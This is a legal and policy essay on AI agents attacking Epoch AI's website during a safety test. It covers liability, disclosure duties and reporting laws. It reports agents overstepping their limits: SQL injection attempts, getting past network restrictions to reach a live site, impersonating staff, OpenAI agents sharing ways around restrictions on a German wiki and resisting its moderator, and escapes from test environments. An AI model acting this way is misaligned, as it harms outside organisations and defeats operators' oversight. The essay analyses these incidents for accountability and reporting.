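An AI agent can't be a defendant, so a court would first have to decide who accessed Epoch AI's website. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a similar question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity sells a browser with an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent away. On 4 August the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court left that ruling in place in September,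 according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In October, Trajectory Labs was the user and Google's position resembled Perplexity's, so the ruling helps Google and suggests that Trajectory Labs is responsible. But Perplexity's users had asked for the shopping, whereas nobody is known to have asked for the attack on Epoch AI. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that no court had decided the question before and that the judges ruled only on the facts of the case. Another court could reasonably decline to extend the ruling to an agent that did something its user never requested.

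The offence also requires that the person obtain information. Since the agents reached no private data, what they did on the first night looks like an attempt. An attempt is a crime under the CFAA only if somebody meant to commit the full offence.

The leading case on authorisation is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the CFAA because the sergeant had permission to use the database, even though the reason was improper. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, whatever the user's motive.

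By that test, Epoch AI's public pages were open. The administrators' accounts, the evaluation logs and whatever the agents tried to reach by SQL injection were closed. The agents clearly had no authorisation for what they attempted on the first night.

The returns to the real site are harder to classify. The agents got past a redirect, a blocked address and a proxy, but these appear to have been restrictions on Trajectory Labs' own network, not barriers set up by Epoch AI. Epoch AI had agreed only to tests on a copy, which might count as withdrawing permission for the original. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that a company violated the CFAA when it kept collecting data from Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. But in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court concluded that the CFAA probably does not cover pages that anyone can read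 without a password. Fetching a public page through a reading service therefore probably falls outside the statute, although it broke the agreement.

### Intent when software chose the act

A CFAA case would probably fail on intent. Congress put the word "intentionally" into the offence in 1986, and the Senate committee's report explained that the act must be the person's conscious objective. Trajectory Labs wanted to see whether its agents would cross a limit, which is different from wanting them to cross it. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

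Cohen and colleagues do find some support for liability in the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. Morris had not meant to cause that damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute required only the access to be intentional. They also cite a 2021 ruling that let a claim proceed against Porsche over the unintended harmful effects of a remote software update.

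Neither case closely matches the October incident. Morris wrote the break-in methods into the program, and Porsche sent the update on purpose. Both intended the access but misjudged its consequences, whereas Trajectory Labs says it never told its agents to break in.

Cohen and colleagues see a second possible basis for liability in the part of the CFAA that covers recklessly causing damage. They argue that a company could be reckless in this sense if it switches off safeguards and leaves a capable model connected to outside networks. That theory fits the summer's hacking tests better than the October experiment, in which Google's safeguards were on and nobody has reported damage to Epoch AI's systems. It also has a gap, because the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

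A prosecutor might instead argue wilful blindness, under which a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that this could matter when an organisation gives a capable agent broad instructions and avoids asking how it carries them out. It also says that earlier warnings could strengthen a case. But the Supreme Court has required that the defendant believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Nobody has shown that anyone at Trajectory Labs thought an attack highly probable before the first night. After that night the company had good reason to think so, but it watched the agents and tried to block them. The blocks were inadequate, but they are evidence that the company did not want the access to happen.

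What the agents understood doesn't establish a company's intent. A company can acquire intent through its employees, but an AI agent isn't an employee. Some of the agents recognised the copy and went looking for the original, which would look deliberate in a person. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the summer's incidents, thinks an agent's awareness could affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but says it does not by itself settle intent.

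According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), most commentators thought CFAA violations unlikely even in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, where the agents did get into other organisations' systems. The argument for a violation is weaker still in the October case. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI, but Alston & Bird points out that the order doesn't expand the statute.

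Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 poses a similar problem because it also depends on a person's intent and knowledge. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause such harm. Such an offence would fit the October facts much better than existing hacking law.

### The 5,000-dollar threshold

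To sue under the CFAA, Epoch AI would also have to meet one of several conditions, and the only realistic one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Under the statute, loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, so staff time spent reading logs should qualify. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit counted the hours Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding.

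Twelve working days at an invented cost of $800 a day would total $9,600, which exceeds the threshold, and seven days would be enough. Trajectory Labs could reply that the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that loss under the statute concerns technological harm, such as corrupted files. But checking whether an intruder altered or copied anything is part of dealing with such harm, so the reply is a stronger objection to counting time spent on press statements than to counting time spent checking logs.

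California's computer-access law has no such threshold, and it lets an owner recover the cost of verifying that a system was not altered. It also covers a person who "causes to be accessed" someone else's computer, which seems to describe starting an agent better than the federal wording. But the person must act knowingly. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judges found Amazon's claim under this law as weak as its federal one, for the same reasons.

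### The policy on good-faith research

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users.

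The October experiment would probably not qualify. Trajectory Labs was studying Argon and had no interest in flaws in Epoch AI's website, so it was not researching the computer that was accessed. The company could argue that safer agents make all websites safer, but that stretches the definition a long way. It would also struggle to show that it had designed the experiment to avoid harm, because the connection was open and the company had added no barrier of its own.

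The policy would matter less than it seems to, because the weak case on intent protects Trajectory Labs more. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it would not stop Epoch AI from suing. It also leaves a gap in protection for AI safety research, because it was written for people who examine a computer for flaws, not people who examine a model that may attack someone else's computer.

### Negligence

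Negligence fits the criticism of Trajectory Labs better because it requires no intent. Epoch AI would have to prove that Trajectory Labs owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is easier to establish for physical harm, because California law generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. Causation also looks straightforward. The attack would not have happened if Trajectory Labs had not started the agents, and an agent's unexpected choice does not change who caused the harm if this kind of outcome was foreseeable. Trajectory Labs could argue that it isn't responsible for some of the staff time, which was spent on a message channel that Epoch AI chose to open.

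The argument over breach would partly be about industry practice. Trajectory Labs says the industry has no common standard for safety testing. Robinson (2026), who runs a publication on legal technology, gives this some support, describing restrictions on outgoing connections and continuous monitoring as recognised ways to manage risk, but not as a settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations. However, following industry practice is not always a defence in American courts. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

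A court would need records to decide any of this. Robinson notes that parties who reasonably expect a lawsuit may have to preserve the logs of their agents and tests, and that a federal court can penalize them if they don't. Trajectory Labs should keep its logs even if it doesn't expect a lawsuit, because they are the best evidence for its statement that nobody ordered an attack.

### Weighing the precautions

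Hand later gave judges a way to decide which precautions a careful party owes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose with nobody on board. Hand reasoned that leaving it unattended was negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was smaller than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attack on Epoch AI would cost $10,000 in staff time and carry a 5% chance of a serious breach costing $1 million. The expected loss from an attack is then $10,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $60,000.

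Suppose also that, before the first event, a careful tester would have estimated a 10% chance of an attack. The expected loss is then $6,000. A program that pauses the agents when their traffic looks suspicious costs $1,000 and prevents 80% of that loss, or $4,800. A fully closed environment with stored web pages costs $10,000 and prevents the whole loss.

After the first event, the chance of another attack is higher, say 50%, so the expected loss is $30,000. A closed environment is also cheaper now, at $4,000, because the company already has a copy of the site.

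| When | Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first event | Automatic pause | $1,000 | $4,800 | Yes |
| Before the first event | Closed environment | $10,000 | $6,000 | No |
| After the first event | Closed environment | $4,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

On these numbers, Trajectory Labs was negligent both times. It had a duty to provide some cheap supervision before the first event and to close the environment afterwards. Even if an automatic pause had already prevented 80% of the later loss, closing the environment would have cost $4,000 and prevented another $6,000 of loss.

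The answer for the first event depends heavily on P, the chance of an attack. A closed environment is required once P passes about 17%, which happens with 40 independent agents if each has only a 1 in 220 chance of attacking. The AI Security Institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest a much higher chance, but that model was given a hacking task and its filters were switched off. Experts could spend much of a trial arguing about P. It matters far less for the later events, because a closed environment at $4,000 is worth its cost whenever P is above about 7%.

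Juries rarely do this calculation, and some of the burden is hard to quantify, particularly the loss of realism in the experiment. But the formula shows why a warning from one's own agents changes what the law requires, even if the possible harm stays the same.

### Why Epoch AI might still recover nothing

Proving carelessness would not be enough, because courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases. If a careless driver wrecks a delivery van, the van's owner can claim for the damage, but shops that lose sales because their deliveries don't arrive generally cannot claim for those losses. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), where businesses near a huge gas leak had lost customers when residents moved away. Judges worry that without the rule, one mistake could lead to an unlimited number of claims.

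Epoch AI lost staff time but, as far as anyone has reported, suffered no property damage. Negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses. The usual reason is to avoid liability to large numbers of people for unpredictable sums, which is a weak reason here because there was one obvious victim with a small loss. California makes exceptions where the parties have a special relationship, but being the likely target of someone's experiment is not an established example. So although negligence best describes the fault, it probably does not cover the loss. The computer-misuse statutes do, but they require a kind of intent or knowledge that nobody has shown.

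The agreement to use a copy of the site might avoid this problem for the later events. If it was a contract, Epoch AI could claim for losses caused by a breach, including purely financial ones. A contract normally requires each side to give something in return, and the press accounts do not say what Epoch AI received. Even without a contract, courts sometimes enforce a promise that the other side reasonably relied on.

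Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of a platform's terms the most immediate basis for legal action when an agent misbehaves there. GitHub confirmed such a breach after an AI Security Institute test in which an agent created accounts on the site. Nothing suggests that the October agents needed accounts with Epoch AI, and courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a visitor never had to accept.

Trespass law protects property against interference and doesn't depend on carelessness, but in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court limited how it applies to computers. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of critical e-mails to as many as 35,000 addresses at the company. Intel complained that its staff had wasted time on them. The court ruled for Hamidi because the e-mails hadn't damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked, and it didn't count the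 lost time as an injury to the computers.

This is very close to Epoch AI's situation, since the traffic was modest and the main loss was people's time. A trespass claim would have a real chance only if the server records showed that the requests slowed the site or that the agents changed something on it.

The employees whose names the agents used would have a different claim. California makes it a crime to knowingly impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud, and it lets the victim sue. But the impersonation must be credible, and messages that arrived through a channel for AI agents probably weren't credible. The victims would also have to show that a human knew about the impersonation and wanted it.

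### The autonomy defence and the division of fault

If a claim did get past these obstacles, California law would bar Trajectory Labs and Google from arguing in their defence that the agents caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out that defence for any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. In civil cases, it therefore excludes the kind of argument that Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap might otherwise support.

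Under AB 316, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. Google could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect a customer to combine an impossible task, an order never to stop and an open connection. The law also does not create new liability, so Epoch AI would still need to prove every element of its claim.

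California courts divide fault by percentage, which is useful in law even though it makes little sense for moral blame. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Epoch AI proves a recoverable loss of $10,000, and a jury assigns 75% of the fault to Trajectory Labs, 20% to Google and 5% to Epoch AI for opening its message channel. Epoch AI's own share would reduce its award to $9,500.

For financial losses, each defendant at fault is liable for the whole award. Epoch AI could collect all $9,500 from Google, which could then claim $7,500 back from Trajectory Labs. If Trajectory Labs had no money, Google would bear the $7,500 as well. This rule spares a victim from having to pursue a defendant who may be unable to pay, but it also gives lawyers a reason to look for a small fault in a large company. Google's terms of service might shift the cost to its customer.

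### Product liability

Epoch AI might try to hold Google liable for selling a defective product. In American product cases, a claimant can often win by proving a defect, without proving that the maker was careless, and bystanders can sue as well as buyers. The CFAA doesn't allow claims for negligent software design, but that limit doesn't affect claims under other laws.

American courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and disagreed about whether it covers software, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the app's design proceed. A court could treat an AI model sold through an API the same way, though some judges would call it a service.

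Epoch AI's larger problem is again the type of loss, because product liability generally excludes purely financial loss. It covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. So even if Argon's impersonation of staff is a defect in the ordinary sense, Epoch AI probably couldn't recover its staff costs this way.

The European Union has settled the question about software. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems. But it would probably not reach the October case, for three separate reasons:

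- It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and Google released Argon in October. A later substantial modification of the model might count as a new product, but it would not change the rules for events that had already happened.
- Only natural persons can claim under it, which excludes Epoch AI as an organisation.
- It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, and it does not cover an employer's staff time.

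The impersonated employees are natural persons, but annoyance at having their names misused is not a medically recognised injury. A European court would first need some connection between the case and Europe, and the published accounts show none.

### Strict liability for dangerous AI activity

Epoch AI could plausibly lose under every one of these rules, which raises the question of whether the law should change. Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this to activities such as blasting with explosives. The usual test is that the activity is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care. An agent experiment that wastes a research group's time does not meet that test.

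In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for extending the idea by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He would also allow punitive damages when a small harm shows that the defendant risked one too large for any court to compensate. Ordinary damages for the October events would cover only a few days of staff time. Under Weil's approach, a court would at least consider what else the same conduct could have led to, though a breach at Epoch AI would still have been far less serious than the catastrophes that concern him.

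There is also an economic argument for strict liability, from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence law makes people take care, but it does not make careful people pay for the harm that remains, so they may do too much of a risky activity. In the invented example, a tester who installs the automatic pause still leaves outsiders with an expected loss of $1,200 per experiment. Over a hundred experiments, the expected loss would be $120,000, and the tester would owe outsiders nothing if it had met the standard of care each time. Under strict liability, the tester would pay for that loss, and Epoch AI would not have to prove what went wrong inside another company.

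Critics can object that this would deter safety testing. A tester would pay for all the harm its experiments cause but get only a small part of the benefit, because everyone who uses or encounters the model gains when somebody finds a flaw. The result would be too little testing. Small companies might stop testing, or avoid the realistic tests most likely to find something. They might also keep quiet after an incident, and without Trajectory Labs' report nobody outside would know what it had told its agents.

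The objection is weaker for tests in a closed environment. An agent that cannot reach outsiders can do them very little harm, so strict liability would add almost nothing to the cost of such a test. Strict liability would mostly discourage testers from connecting agents to outside systems without the owners' agreement. It would also matter whether the rule covered ordinary businesses running the same agents. If it covered only testers, the law would penalise them for looking for the danger while treating businesses that ignored it less harshly.

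The objection has more force when the possible loss is large. A bill for $10,000 wouldn't stop a serious testing company, but a small chance of owing millions might, especially if no insurer would cover it. A legislature could address this by making experimenters strictly liable only for the reasonable cost of responding when their agents attack a system without its owner's consent. An organisation in Epoch AI's position could then recover its staff costs without a long argument about fault or intent, and negligence law would still govern claims for larger losses. This would require an exception to the usual bar on recovering purely financial loss, but a narrow one, because only those the agents had attacked could claim, and only for the cost of responding.

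## Who had to be told, and what is known of Google's response

An organisation that finds agents attacking its website can't ask anyone to explain or pay until it knows whose agents they are. Epoch AI learned this within a day because Trajectory Labs told it. There is also a case for telling the model provider, the authorities and the public, who each need the information for a different purpose.

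### Four duties to tell

The affected organisation needs to be told so that it can limit the harm. It can block the traffic, warn staff that a message from a colleague may be fake, or change a password before an agent uses it. These steps become less useful with each hour of delay, so an experimenter should contact the organisation as soon as it knows whose system its agents have reached, even if it knows little else. It should stop the agents first, which takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone answering.

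The provider needs to be told so that it can fix the model or its safeguards, because other customers are running the same model. A day's delay hardly matters for retraining, which takes weeks or longer. It matters more for checking other accounts for the same pattern and saving records that would otherwise be deleted, both of which the provider can do quickly. A day or two seems a reasonable limit for notifying the provider.

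Authorities need reports for oversight. A regulator that hears from many companies can notice when the same failure recurs, and it can check a company's claims about its own safeguards. Reporting to authorities is rarely urgent unless the danger is continuing. If agents were still active in a hospital's network, the experimenter should call the police or a cybersecurity agency immediately, because they might help stop the agents.

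The public needs an account so that other testers can change their set-ups and website owners can check their own logs. Willison quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, on an investigation into whether its sites had been affected in a similar way to others. The investigation found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents. Wikimedia would have had much less reason to look if nobody had published the earlier cases.

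Public disclosure can usually wait for weeks, and sometimes it should. If the October agents had found a real weakness in Epoch AI's site, an account published the next day would have helped other attackers find it. Security researchers customarily wait before publishing the details of a flaw. Google's own Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw first. In July 2025 it also began a trial of announcing that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, without describing the flaw. An experimenter could similarly announce that its agents reached an outside system, that the owner knows and that a full report will follow.

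A ninety-day wait before disclosure would be too long for most agent incidents. The wait gives a software maker time to repair a flaw before attackers learn about it. But a provider may need much longer to change how a model behaves under pressure, and attackers gain little from learning that an impossible task can set off an attack, since they can simply tell a model to attack. Once the affected website is safe, further secrecy protects almost nobody and leaves other testers likely to repeat the experiment.

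Publishing a report is also a poor way to notify a provider. Someone at Google may read it, but it wouldn't normally include the account number or full logs that Google would need to find the runs in its own records.

### The dates in October and November

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI both published their reports on 13 November, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, an essay by a technology adviser (Neely, 2026). The sequence ended that day, but it still has no exact start date.

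| Step | When |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI detects unusual activity | During the first event, probably no earlier than 13 October |
| Trajectory Labs detects the attacks | Unknown, but by the next morning |
| Trajectory Labs notifies Epoch AI | The next morning |
| Trajectory Labs notifies Google | No date reported |
| Trajectory Labs suspends all its safety tests | 2 November |
| Both organisations publish reports | 13 November |

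The notice to Epoch AI came fairly quickly, but too late to help on the first night. If Trajectory Labs had been watching the agents, it could have phoned that evening.

According to Neely, Trajectory Labs' report describes a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, which may explain part of this. Neely doesn't say which events the gap affected, but it makes a lack of monitoring somewhat more likely than a slow decision about whom to contact. A company that runs agents needs a second person who can stop them and knows whom to call.

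Publication came at most 31 days after the first event and 11 days after the tests stopped. AISI was faster in the summer, publishing within eight days of the end of its agents' activity. A month is still reasonable for two small organisations that had to compare records, and testers already had plenty of warnings from earlier incidents. But the tests continued for part of that month, which weakens the case for waiting, because some of what needed disclosing was still happening.

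### What is known about Google

凤凰网's summary of Trajectory Labs' report covers the notice to Epoch AI and the company's admissions, but mentions no notice to Google. A news search on 5 December 2026 found no statement by Google about the October events, and no news report of when or through which channel Google heard about them, what material it received or how it answered.

Trajectory Labs may well have contacted Google privately before publicly naming Google's model. If it didn't, Google could have learned of the events from the two reports on 13 November, or from headlines that named the model four days later. Someone at the company has very likely noticed.

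Choosing where to report the behaviour may have been difficult. In October 2025 Google opened a reward programme for security flaws in its AI products, but it directed complaints about a model's output to the feedback tools inside the products. An agent that impersonates a stranger's colleagues fits neither channel well, because it isn't a flaw in Google's own security, and a feedback form meant for a bad answer is poorly suited to reporting 40 agents and several rounds of tests. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that providers accept reports of a much wider range of flaws, in a standard format, with shared infrastructure for passing them to every company they concern.

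A tester may also hesitate to report its own experiment to the company that can close its account, especially if its agents broke the company's terms of use. Longpre and other colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such terms discourage independent research, and that providers should promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. Trajectory Labs went public anyway, but another tester might not report what happened.

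The coverage leaves at least these questions open:

- Did Google's monitoring flag the traffic? If it did so on the first night, the monitoring can recognise this kind of conduct, and the next question is why nobody stopped it. If it never did, Google has a gap to close.
- Did Google examine its logs, and do they confirm that the agents ran on Argon?
- Did it change the model or its safeguards? Outsiders could get a partial answer by repeating the task in a closed environment, but they couldn't tell whether any improvement was a response to October.
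- Did it contact Epoch AI? A private conversation could have taken place without leaving any public trace.
- Did it restrict Trajectory Labs' account, or ask the company for its records?

Google's published description of its safeguards doesn't help much with these questions. Google's safety report on Argon covers post-launch monitoring and account enforcement in less than a page.

Time matters most for the logs, because Google may delete them after 55 days. Even if Google first learned of the events when the reports came out, it had more than three weeks to save the earliest logs.

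Google may have acted without saying so publicly. Companies often avoid discussing a customer's account in public, and an investigation may still be going on. Constantin reported that Google was also the last of the four companies in the Irregular case to go public. That makes a long silence less surprising, but it doesn't show whether Google fixes problems privately.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's handling of an incident on an obscure German wiki shows how much a company's action on an incident can differ from its disclosure. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, quotes the outside researchers who found the incident. OpenAI's agents had a task that involved looking things up on the web. They were supposed to be able only to read the internet, but they found a way to use that read access to write to the wiki. Clark doesn't explain how,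 but this can happen, for example, when a website accepts text as part of a web address, so that a request to open the page also changes it.

The agents used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. In *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, Townsend (2026) says they made 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months and worked against the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. According to the researchers Clark quotes, activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened.

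OpenAI seems to have acted within a day. Clark dates the episode to mid-June, but the public learned of it only when the press reported it in early September. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) links the silence to the similarity between the wiki posts and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have investigated the wiki incident as part of the larger attack, which would be a decent reason for a short delay. It may also have wanted to avoid a second embarrassing story. The company has since acknowledged the incident and says it is working on a framework for when and how to share such cases.

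OpenAI could have told the wiki's moderator without any framework. A moderator who has to delete thousands of posts needs to know where they come from and whom to ask to stop them, and a short e-mail would have been enough. A public account of the episode could reasonably take longer, although publishing it earlier would have alerted other testers that agents with restricted access might build themselves a message board. Trajectory Labs can't blame that delay for what happened in October, because the episode had been public for over a month by then.

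A search in July for OpenAI's response to the wiki would have found nothing, but it would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI had let the agents carry on. Google may likewise have acted without any public record of it. Outsiders can't assume that it did, though, since people learned of OpenAI's apparent intervention only because researchers reconstructed the activity.

### What a useful notice contains

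*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines what an investigator needs to explain why an agent caused harm. It distinguishes three kinds of cause: system causes, such as the model's training data; contextual causes, such as an instruction hidden in a web page; and cognitive causes, such as the agent misunderstanding what the user wants. Public descriptions of an incident rarely separate these causes because the evidence is often private.

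They recommend three kinds of evidence, each of which would help with the October events:

| Evidence | What it would include in October | What it could help to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, the model's outputs and any available reasoning, tool requests and results, with times | Whether an agent knew it had returned to the real site, and when the first agent began to probe |
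| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, standing instructions, active safeguards | Whether Google's filters should have caught the messages |
| Information about tools | Browser, command line, proxy, package cache, and what each could reach | How agents meant to use a copy got back to the original |

No single party has all of this information. Trajectory Labs has the instructions and the tools, while Google knows what its safeguards did. Google may also have the only full record of the model's reasoning, since its API has given customers summaries of earlier Gemini models' reasoning. If the same was true of Argon, Trajectory Labs' logs may show that an agent "looked for the live site" but not the steps that led it there, and an investigator would then need Google's copy to see them.

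The first notice to an affected organisation should be short. Epoch AI needed to know that the agents belonged to Trajectory Labs, which addresses they came from, when they had started, whether they had stopped, and the phone number of someone who could switch them off. A company can send that within minutes, and waiting until it understands the cause puts the quality of its explanation ahead of the recipient's safety.

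A notice to Google would need different details:

- the account and the exact model version
- the start and end time of each run, so that Google can match them with its own records
- the complete instructions, including the order never to stop
- examples of the worst outputs and of runs in which agents given the same task behaved well
- a request to save the relevant records
- a contact at Epoch AI, if Epoch AI agrees

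Google also needs the runs that went well to judge how often Argon attacks under these instructions. Without them, it might train the model against particular phrases in the worst messages and miss the conditions that produce such messages.

The public report can leave out working details of an exploit, any passwords the agents found and the names of the impersonated employees. It should include the wording of the task and the number of runs, because other testers can't learn much without them.

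### The attempts on Library and Archives Canada

Outside researchers can sometimes discover an incident without any of this private evidence, but they may not be able to tell who was responsible. Cable and colleagues found attempts on Library and Archives Canada, the country's national archive, in the public records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches a page when a user asks to save it. Agents had sent requests through Arquivo.pt, which keeps what it fetches, so the requests were still there months later.

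The captured traffic included 899 requests to the Canadian archive's search service, made on 28 May and 9 June 2026 and connected with divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen, about 1.4%, carried attack inputs instead of ordinary searches, and the attempts apparently failed. Someone reading a log of this traffic could easily miss them or mistake them for the random probing that most large websites receive.

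Cable and colleagues published on 30 September, 113 days after the second set of requests. They did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled earlier activity they had traced to the company. By the next day, Canada saw no breach and OpenAI was reviewing the matter, according to *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive* (Constantin, 2026).

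The same researchers had found an SQL injection attempt made on 17 June against a US Department of Education website, among more than 200,000 requests. They told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt and five days before they published. A department spokesperson said it had observed no impact on its services. Telling the affected organisation first was sensible, but by then there was nothing to stop, and only the party running the agents could have given notice early enough to be useful.

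That party may not have known. An agent that is supposed to look up school statistics doesn't report that it tried an attack while doing so, and a company running thousands of agents won't read every step. This is a reason to monitor agents, since a company can't disclose an attack it hasn't noticed. The October case was different because Trajectory Labs was studying how its agents would misbehave, so it had good reason to read their logs.

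Sometimes there is nobody to ask. Transluce, the research organisation that published this work, also lists a volunteer's post of 14 October about agents that may have been searching historical newspapers across five archives. The entry lists the model and operator as unknown. Epoch AI could have gone months without knowing either if Trajectory Labs had kept quiet.

### Which reporting laws could apply

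Neely argues that no regulator required either October report. That seems right, because the main AI laws place the duty to report on companies that develop models and set the threshold at severe harm.

| Law | Who must report | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
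| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Largely follows California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |

As far as anyone knows, Trajectory Labs falls outside all three provisions because it tests models and doesn't train them at this scale, not because it is small. A large bank that ran the same experiment would have no duty to report under them either.

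Google is almost certainly covered in California, so the question there is whether the October events were serious enough. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
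3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour.

The first three clearly don't apply. The fourth seems closer, but the agents deceived Epoch AI's staff, not Google, and got around Trajectory Labs' network restrictions. The experiment was also meant to find out whether agents would cross limits. Google therefore probably had no duty to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it did report, the public might not know, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests.

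The RAISE Act wasn't yet in force in October. The same events in February 2027 would still be too minor to report, so the shorter deadline would make no difference.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the breach of rights could arguably apply to the October events. The agents misused real people's names, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the misuse would count only if it breached European law, and no published account connects the events with Europe.

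Google has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to property within 15. Failed attempts on one website, with no private data accessed, are probably not a serious breach.

Under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, a business that uses one must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a tester to notify a provider. Agents looking for mathematics answers aren't a high-risk system, but the rule could be a model for a duty to tell companies like Google.

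Ordinary data-breach laws wouldn't fill the gap. California's law requires an organisation to tell residents when an unauthorised person acquires certain personal information from its systems. If the agents had obtained such data, the duty would have fallen mainly on Epoch AI, the victim. Either organisation could have reported the attacks voluntarily to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and may have done so.

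### The European investigations and the research exemption

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models. If Google offers Argon in the EU, the Commission could ask how the model behaved in October, even if Google had no duty to report this unprompted. Neely also says that no regulator has the mandate to ask about incidents like these, which is too strong given the Commission's power.

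The Commission already seems to be using its powers in response to other incidents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported in October that the Commission was asking the two companies how they contain and test their models.

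Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such tests. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's research prototype, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, seems a strong candidate for this exclusion because customers couldn't buy it.

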